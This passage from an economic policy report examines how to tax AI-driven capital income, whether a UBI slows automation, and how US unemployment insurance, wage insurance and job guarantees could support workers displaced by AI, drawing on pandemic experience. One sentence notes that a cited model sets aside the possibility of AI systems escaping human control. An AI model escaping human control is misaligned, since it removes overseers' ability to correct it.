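| Consumption | Useful during the transition | Weaker than a capital tax | Takes a larger share from the poor |
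| Land and energy | Hard to avoid | Probably similar to a capital tax | Small base at present |
| Physical capital | Reduces inequality | The main base left | Owners can move capital abroad |

A charge each time someone uses an AI model, shown in the second row, could work in the short run, while a few companies earn large profits from their models. In the long run, however, the profits go to whoever owns the machines that run the models. A consumption tax would also miss much of the output of an economy that AI dominates if AI systems use that output to build more machines, because people never buy it.

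Capital ownership is very unequal, so a tax on it would fall on relatively few people. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In the long-run version of the model, the variance of incomes is proportional to (1 − *t*)², where *t* is the tax rate on capital income. A 50 per cent tax therefore reduces the variance to a quarter of its level without the tax and halves the typical gap between incomes.

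The payment itself does not change inequality by this measure, because adding $12,000 to every income leaves the dollar gaps between incomes the same. The measure does not capture how much the first $12,000 matters to a person with no income.

The payment also has to grow with the economy. If output grew by 10 per cent a year, a payment that began as a tenth of output and then stayed fixed would be worth less than 4 per cent of it after ten years. A government could index the UBI to output or to capital income, which would grow faster than output while capital's share was rising. If output doubled and capital's share went from 40 to 80 per cent, indexing to output would double the payment, while indexing to capital income would quadruple it. Growiec and colleagues favour indexing to capital income, though they expect owners of capital to lobby for an index that grows more slowly.

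Universal basic capital would give people shares in capital instead of cash. Their payments would automatically grow with capital income. Sales of the shares would have to be restricted, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again.

The model is a framework for comparing policies, not a forecast. It assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production and that people keep investing. The second assumption matters most for the capital tax. In the formula, a tax of nearly 100 per cent almost eliminates inequality, but in reality few people would build a data centre if the government took nearly all the income from it. Growiec and colleagues also set aside the possibility that AI systems escape human control, in which case tax policy would hardly matter.

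### Why a UBI might not slow automation

Displaced workers who lose their wages buy less. Some people hope that a UBI would also protect the economy from this fall in demand, because a payment to everyone would keep customers spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, agree that a UBI would raise spending, but in their model it does not change how many workers firms replace.

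Suppose seven identical firms sell to the same customers. Each pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so automating the task saves $70. If one firm automates, its worker recovers $30 of her lost $100 from a new job or benefits, which leaves her with $70 less income. She would have spent half of that $70 on the seven firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $35. The firm that replaced her loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

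Each further task is harder to automate than the last. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $70 but loses it $5 in sales, and the added difficulty costs $1 for every percentage point of tasks already automated. The firm will stop at 65 per cent, where the added cost equals the remaining $65 gain. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of sales lost across the group and stop at 35 per cent. Each firm automates more than is good for the group even if it understands this, because by holding back alone it would give up profit to protect its rivals' sales.

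If a UBI is added, people spend more, and every firm's sales rise by the same amount whether it automates or not. Automating the next task still saves $70 and costs the firm $5 in sales, so the firm stops at 65 per cent as before. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since a firm that keeps only 70 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A UBI could even make things worse, because higher sales may attract more firms into the market, and each would then bear a smaller share of the lost demand.

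A tax on each automated task does work in the model when it equals the loss the firm imposes on its rivals. Here the tax is $30, and it reduces automation to 35 per cent of tasks. It would not pay for a UBI, though. For every 100 tasks it would raise $1,050, while the workers who did the 35 automated tasks would lose $3,500 in wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining or on transfers to displaced workers. Unlike a UBI, a payment only to people who have lost work replaces some of the spending each layoff removes, so it reduces the problem directly.

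The result depends on the assumptions that there is one industry and one period, firms are identical, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Even if owners spent half of their profits on those products, firms in the example would still automate about 61 per cent of tasks. If wages fell as automation spread, the gap would narrow but not close. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, however, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

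A more serious difficulty is that the model includes firms' losses from lower prices but not their customers' gains. Firms in the basic version produce just as much after automating as before, so when demand falls, they sell the same goods at a lower price. In the version where AI raises output, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates to revive spending. It gives good reason to think that a UBI doesn't change firms' incentive to automate, but weaker reason to think that firms automate too much.

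Not everyone would see this as a defect of a UBI. Josh McGee, who founded the campaign group Basic Income Australia, told Ziffer that a country should adopt one in order to automate more, because people with a secure income will be less afraid of losing their jobs. On this view, the government should let automation proceed and tax the proceeds. A profits tax that leaves firms' decisions unchanged would then be attractive because it raises money without shrinking the tax base. In practice, such a tax may still discourage investment or drive it abroad, and the model includes neither effect.

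### Countries without AI firms

If an Australian company replaces its bookkeepers with an American AI service, Australia loses the tax on their wages, while much of the profit goes to the United States. Growiec and colleagues represent this as the share of capital or AI income that belongs to foreigners. If that share is 80 per cent, residents receive 20 cents of each dollar of this income. A 50 per cent tax on residents' capital income would then raise 10 cents of each dollar, compared with 50 cents if residents owned all the capital.

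Foreign ownership can even make such a country look more equal, because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere. Its people are poorer all the same.

A government in this position could tax consumption or land within its borders, or charge companies according to their local sales, wherever they keep their profits. Customers would probably pay part of a sales-based charge through higher prices. A tax on automation is riskier for a country acting alone because firms might move the automated work abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn. Coordination between countries would help, but those that host AI companies have the least reason to share the revenue.

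A country can also get some of the money back by owning part of the foreign companies. Growiec and colleagues leave out income from investments abroad, which makes the outlook for a country like Australia seem worse than it is. Australians already hold foreign shares through their superannuation, and if AI makes those companies more profitable, some of the gain will return to Australia. Most of it would go to people who had earned well for many years, so sharing it with everyone would still require a tax or a public fund.

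Poorer countries have much less money to draw on. South Africa's Treasury already doubts that it can afford to make its small emergency grant permanent. If AI replaced workers in the country's call centres and offices while the profits went overseas, more people would need the grant and the government would have less revenue to pay for it.

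## Designing income support for workers displaced by AI

The $600 supplement was a flat sum because state computers could not tailor it to each worker's wage. Democrats in Congress had wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but many states ran their unemployment systems on decades-old software, and the Labor Department warned that reprogramming it would take months. Congress instead used the gap between the average claimant's previous wage, about $970 a week, and the average state benefit, about $370. Displacement by AI would probably come more slowly than a lockdown, so governments have time to build systems that can calculate individual payments.

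### Delays, exclusion and fraud

States struggled to pay even the flat sum. New claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, and almost every state's computer system crashed in April 2020 (Evermore 2026, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*). The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days after the law passed to pay the first $600 supplements and 38 days to pay the first benefits to self-employed and gig workers.

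Politics caused further delays. After the supplement lapsed in July, President Trump announced a replacement of $400 a week and told states to pay $100 of it, which they didn't have. The administration then let them count their ordinary benefits as their share. By the time the federal money ran out on 5 September, fewer than half the states had started paying.

The benefit for self-employed people was easy to steal because no employer could contradict a false claim. By May 2020 international crime rings were filing false claims in large numbers, and some states stopped all payments while they looked for a way to block them. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

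Efforts to stop fraud also hurt honest claimants. California froze about 1.1 million claims at the end of 2020, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office reports that more than half were genuine. According to Evermore, the Labor Department told states that autumn that they needed to know why each person had been out of work in every week of the year. Several states had asked only once, so they wrote to everyone again and had to treat people who didn't answer as overpaid, even if the letter had never reached them. In the *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act*, Wyden and Crapo, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, later proposed letting states forgive such debts and giving prosecutors ten years instead of five to pursue fraud.

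The Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2022 that about three-quarters of unemployed Americans who had worked in the past year had not applied for unemployment benefits, most often because they thought they weren't eligible. Those who qualify may get little. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Florida, which pays up to $275 a week for 12 weeks. New graduates get nothing because they have no earnings to insure, although theirs are the jobs AI seems most likely to have affected so far.

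Evermore works for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for better unemployment benefits, and still considers the pandemic programmes a great success. Those programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people. The fraud figures may also overstate the risk in a slower crisis, when officials would have time to check claims before paying them.

### Tax offices and mobile phones

The Internal Revenue Service sent the first stimulus payments about two weeks after Congress approved them. It already had most people's incomes, addresses and often bank details from their tax returns. But a tax return describes last year's income, so it can't identify someone who has just lost a job. Tax offices are therefore better suited to paying nearly everyone than to paying only the unemployed. They also miss people who don't file. In October 2022 the IRS wrote to more than 9 million people who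 seemed to be owed pandemic payments or tax credits and had not claimed them.

Canada's tax agency helped pay CERB, and the government accepted applicants' own statements that they were eligible. Money usually arrived within days. The Auditor General later found that C$4.6 billion in pandemic benefits had gone to ineligible people, and that payments of at least C$27.4 billion to individuals and employers needed further investigation.

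Togo had no tax records for most of its workers, so in April 2020 it began paying them by mobile phone. People dialled a short code and entered their voter card number. The voter register listed each person's occupation and home district, which let the government pay informal workers in locked-down areas almost at once. Anyone without a voter card or access to a phone received nothing.

The government would need less information to pay a UBI than to make any of these payments. It would have to know that each recipient exists, lives in the country and isn't claiming twice, but not whether she worked last week or why she stopped. Californian officials could not have frozen a UBI claim over someone's work history. But the United States has no complete register of its residents, and the people missing from tax records are often the ones who most need the money.

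### Paying people or preserving jobs

Wage subsidies such as JobKeeper spare workers from having to apply for benefits. They can also preserve the extra value workers produce in jobs they know well. Suppose a hotel manager produces $100 a week more at her own hotel than she would anywhere else, because she knows the building, the suppliers and the staff. If a lockdown closes the hotel for three months and she would otherwise have stayed another five years, losing her permanently wastes about $26,000. If the hotel never reopens, that value is already lost, and she probably isn't looking for another job while she is on the subsidy.

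Subsidies are expensive for each job they save, because much of the money goes to jobs that would have survived anyway. Economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia estimated that one in five workers on JobKeeper would have lost their jobs without it. In the United States, David Autor and his co-authors estimated that forgivable loans to small businesses cost between $170,000 and $257,000 for each job they preserved for a year. Unemployment benefits go only to people who have lost work, but they don't keep workers attached to their employers.

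Long subsidies may also harm the workers they cover. The e61 Institute reported in 2025 that people covered by both JobKeeper and JobSaver, a scheme that supported businesses in New South Wales during the 2021 lockdown, later earned about A$3,000 less in a year than similar workers whose jobs had not been subsidised. The subsidies may have kept people in weak firms while others moved to better ones. But firms had to lose a lot of turnover to qualify for each scheme, so those that qualified twice were probably in trouble, and their staff might have earned less even without the subsidies.

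AI displacement is closer to a hotel closing permanently than to one closing for the pandemic. If an employer can replace an $80,000 accountant with a $20,000 AI service, a subsidy would have to be worth at least $60,000 a year to persuade the employer to keep her. It would have to continue until she retired and grow as AI became cheaper. Some governments might still pay it because a job gives people more than money, but they would be paying for the job's value to her rather than for what she produces.

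Preserving jobs makes more sense where AI takes over only part of the work. Under work sharing, a firm that needs a fifth fewer hours can put everyone on a four-day week, and the state pays workers part of an unemployment benefit for the lost day. Evermore thinks American employers could have used work sharing much more in the pandemic. After AI displacement, it would give a firm time to find new tasks for its staff, but if the lost hours never come back, it too becomes a permanent subsidy.

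### The proposals of 2026

Many American bills on AI and jobs are about training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The main income support proposals differ in what a person must do or prove to get the money.

| Proposal | Who gets it | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed unemployment insurance | Employees, with a separate allowance for gig workers and others | Losing a job | A new job, or 26 to 52 weeks |
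| Payments for retraining | Workers displaced by AI or other technology | Displacement and enrolment in training | The end of training or a time limit |
| Wage insurance | People whose new job pays less than their old one | Starting the new job | Usually two years |
| Job guarantee | Anyone willing to do the work | Asking for a job | Leaving it |
| UBI | Everyone | Nothing beyond living in the country | Death or emigration |

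The draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) covers the first two rows. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released it on 23 October, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. A worker would get 75 per cent of her average weekly pay in her best recent quarter, up to a state ceiling of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. States already hold quarterly wage records, and they would have until January 2028 to adapt their systems. This addresses the problem that led to the flat $600 payment, but anyone displaced before then may have to rely on the old rules.

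Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits under a new bill could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. People displaced by technological change could get "Transition Wages" for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained, although another report that Blake cites puts the maximum income support at two years. Gig workers and others outside the ordinary system would get a jobseeker's allowance. According to OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2021), an earlier version of the bill set this allowance at $250 a week and took the idea from the pandemic benefit for the self-employed. Blake thinks the bill has little chance in a Senate without a Democratic majority.

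The pandemic evidence supports paying more to people who have lost their income, since they spent the extra money quickly and cut back sharply when it stopped. It is less reassuring about whether higher benefits would keep people out of work for longer. Raising benefits by half, from 50 to 75 per cent of wages, would lengthen a typical 20-week spell of unemployment to about 22 weeks by e61's rule of thumb, or to 25 weeks by the median estimate from before the pandemic. The response to the $600 supplement was much smaller, but that payment lasted four months and came during a shortage of jobs, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a permanent reform.

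Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that new safety nets could leave millions of workers idle. If each unemployed person spent two to five more weeks out of work, that would be a real drawback, but it would fall far short of the outcome they warn about. The risk would be greater if benefits lasted for years.

The Act also reduces the penalty for part-time work by barring states from cutting a claimant's benefit until her earnings pass a third of it. A claimant with a benefit of $867 a week could earn $289 without losing any of it. If she earned $400 and the state deducted every dollar above the limit, she would have $1,156 in total.

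### One accountant under three systems

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant earned $1,600 a week until her firm replaced her with AI. She lives in a state where the average wage is $1,300 a week and the maximum unemployment benefit is now $500. After a few months, someone offers her a job at $1,100 a week. The table compares a repeat of the $600 supplement, the Act's minimum benefit, and a UBI of $1,000 a month that replaces unemployment benefits. It ignores tax.

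| | Flat supplement | Percentage benefit | UBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment while out of work | $1,100 | $867 | $231 |
| Share of her old pay | 69% | 54% | 14% |
| Weekly payment after 26 weeks, if national unemployment is low | $0 | $0 unless she retrains | $231 |
| Weekly income if she takes the new job | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,331 |
| Weekly gain from taking it in the first 26 weeks | $0 | $233 | $1,100 |

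The Act's formula would give her three-quarters of her wage, or $1,200, but the ceiling reduces this to $867, little more than half her wage. A cashier who had earned $500 would get the full 75 per cent, while the flat supplement would give the cashier 170 per cent of that wage.

The UBI pays the accountant least when she most needs money, and it would take almost two and a half years to give her as much as the flat supplement does in six months. But it is the only one of the three that would still pay her if she took the worse job, or if she were out of work in the second year and not retraining. If she could also keep her ordinary $500 benefit, she would start with $731 a week, so most of the UBI's disadvantage for someone like her comes from using it to replace unemployment insurance.

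None of the three provides health insurance, which Edwards (2026) calls the main obstacle to any long-term programme for unemployed Americans. A laid-off worker can usually stay on her employer's plan if she also pays the employer's share. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, or $520 a week, which is 60 per cent of the accountant's percentage benefit. In 2021, Congress paid these premiums in full for six months for people who had lost their jobs.

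### Triggers that miss an occupation

An automatic trigger starts or extends payments when a chosen statistic passes a set threshold, without a new vote. The events of 2020 are a good argument for one, because the $600 supplement expired that summer while unemployment was above 10 per cent, and Congress did not agree on a successor until late December.

A trigger based on total unemployment would do little for accountants displaced by AI. The United States has about 1.6 million accountants and auditors in a labour force of roughly 172 million. If AI put half of them out of work at once and none found another job, unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 4.5 per cent. Reaching 8.5 per cent would require another 6.9 million unemployed people, more than four times the whole profession. Measuring unemployment state by state hardly helps, because accountants are spread across the country. A slow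 decline in accounting jobs would be even harder to detect, because some accountants would retire early or take worse jobs and never count as unemployed.

Triggers can also switch off too early if high unemployment lasts. Under one rule, a state pays extra weeks of benefits when its unemployment rate is at least 6.5 per cent and at least a tenth higher than in the same period of one of the previous two years. If AI pushed the rate from 4 to 8 per cent and it stayed there, the extra weeks would stop after about two years because the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the previous two years. One section of the Act revises the triggers.

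The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would start support automatically when layoffs spike. This would get help to workers faster, but it would miss job losses at employers that shrink by not hiring. A separate trigger for each occupation would detect losses among accountants, for example, but it would need reliable monthly figures for hundreds of occupations, and surveys reach too few people in most of them. Employers could also distort the figures by changing job titles.

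The simplest alternative is to base the extension on each person's circumstances. Anyone who had worked for several years and searched for six months without success could get further support, whatever the national unemployment rate. This would cover the accountant, but it would also pay some people who could have found work if they had accepted lower pay.

### Whether AI workers need a programme of their own

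Transition Wages depend on why a person lost her job, a condition the United States has used before. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and extra weeks of benefits for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, whose investigators decided whether trade was responsible. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) treats the program as a precedent for AI.

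AI would make that judgement harder. An accountant who loses her job because her firm's clients moved to a competitor that had bought AI software is displaced by AI, just like one whose own firm bought it, but she may have no way to prove it. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". She argues that nobody knows which workers AI will hit, and that a general safety net works whoever they turn out to be.

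*A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (Beech, 2026), from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, also puts general reform first. It recommends higher benefits that last longer, common eligibility rules, better data and services designed around workers. It would also change employers' incentives. American firms usually pay more unemployment tax when more of their former workers claim benefits, which gives them a reason to contest claims. Beech warns that a separate AI programme might depend on Congress to renew it, as the trade programme did. That programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when its authority lapsed.

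Experience during the pandemic supports this caution. The separate benefit for self-employed workers took longer to arrive than the supplement, and its special rules produced many of the false overpayments. But it also reached people the ordinary system excluded, and Congress could not have rebuilt that system in March 2020.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* agrees that benefits should be higher and last longer, but points out that unemployment insurance was not designed for long disruptions or retraining. The organisation's broader plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will destroy does not justify delay. Workers with savings can wait for a good job, but Equitable Growth cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 37 per cent of Americans could not pay a $400 expense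 with cash or its equivalent.

The pandemic tested training less than any other part of these plans, since most people expected to go back to the same kind of work. The trade programme provides better evidence. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. He estimated that getting into the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the annual gain faded. Evermore doubts that most people need long courses. She would rather restore the public Employment Service, where an adviser with good local data could show the accountant which growing fields already use her skills.

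### Insuring the next wage

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) presents a costed plan to insure workers against disruption by AI. Litan has worked on this idea since at least 2001, when he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance. It would replace about half of the difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the layoff.

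The accountant who took the $1,100 job would earn $500 a week less than before. Half of that is $250, but the annual limit would hold the payment to about $192 a week, bringing her income to about $1,292 while the payments lasted. Unlike an unemployment benefit, the payment rewards her for taking the job. It might also subsidise employers who offer low pay, because they would know the government would make up part of the difference.

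The trade programme included a small version for workers aged 50 and over. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below 50 and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. Our accountant would have been five years too young, and her new salary would have exceeded the programme's $50,000 limit.

Wage insurance pays only people who find a new job, and the early benefit cut-offs of 2021 show why that is a limitation. By September, most of the people affected had not replaced their lost benefits with earnings, and wage insurance would have given nothing to those who hadn't found work. It could be the best value of all these proposals if AI leaves plenty of jobs at lower wages, but if there are too few jobs, it would help only the people who found one.

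### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

Edwards suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the American national service programme. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. A guarantee that depends on mass unemployment could miss the accountants for the same reason as the 8.5 per cent trigger. A standing guarantee needs no trigger because people apply when they need work.

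India already had such a guarantee when the pandemic began, entitling each rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In the year from April 2020, the scheme provided 3.9 billion days of work, up from 2.7 billion the year before, and about 75 million households took part. It expanded without a new programme, although many people still got fewer days than they wanted. In rich countries, a public job would have been a poor substitute for cash in spring 2020 because workplaces were closed to stop infection.

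In October 2020, a small job guarantee in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering work to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that it raised participants' incomes and gave them more social contact and structure. Because the participants were long-term unemployed, this result is more relevant to permanent displacement than most pandemic findings. The accountant might benefit less. At $18 an hour, a full-time public job would pay her $720 a week, which is less than half of her old wage and less than the percentage benefit, and it would take up the time she needs to retrain.

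A UBI leaves that decision to her. The pandemic evidence for a UBI is strongest on speed and simplicity, and the 2021 Child Tax Credit suggests that most parents don't stop working when they get money they can keep. But the evidence undermines the idea that a UBI could replace unemployment insurance, because the largest gains in 2020 came from large payments to people with little other income. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that the goal of policy should be "economic dignity", which includes good jobs, rather than a UBI.

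*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes preparing for both short spells of unemployment and lasting mass joblessness. If AI causes only short spells, the government should insure people's earnings and help them move to new work. If joblessness is widespread and lasting, it should guarantee an income and worry less about whether people look for jobs. A government could build both systems in advance, with a small UBI that it could raise later and an unemployment benefit for people who had recently lost a wage. A displaced accountant would receive the unemployment benefit first and fall back on the UBI.

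It is hard to know when to raise the UBI. Studies in 2026 had still not established whether AI had displaced many workers or almost none, and a government that waited for certainty could leave people without support for years. One practical signal is how many people use up their unemployment benefits without finding work. States already count them, and unlike the national unemployment rate, these figures can show whether those people come mostly from one occupation, such as accounting.
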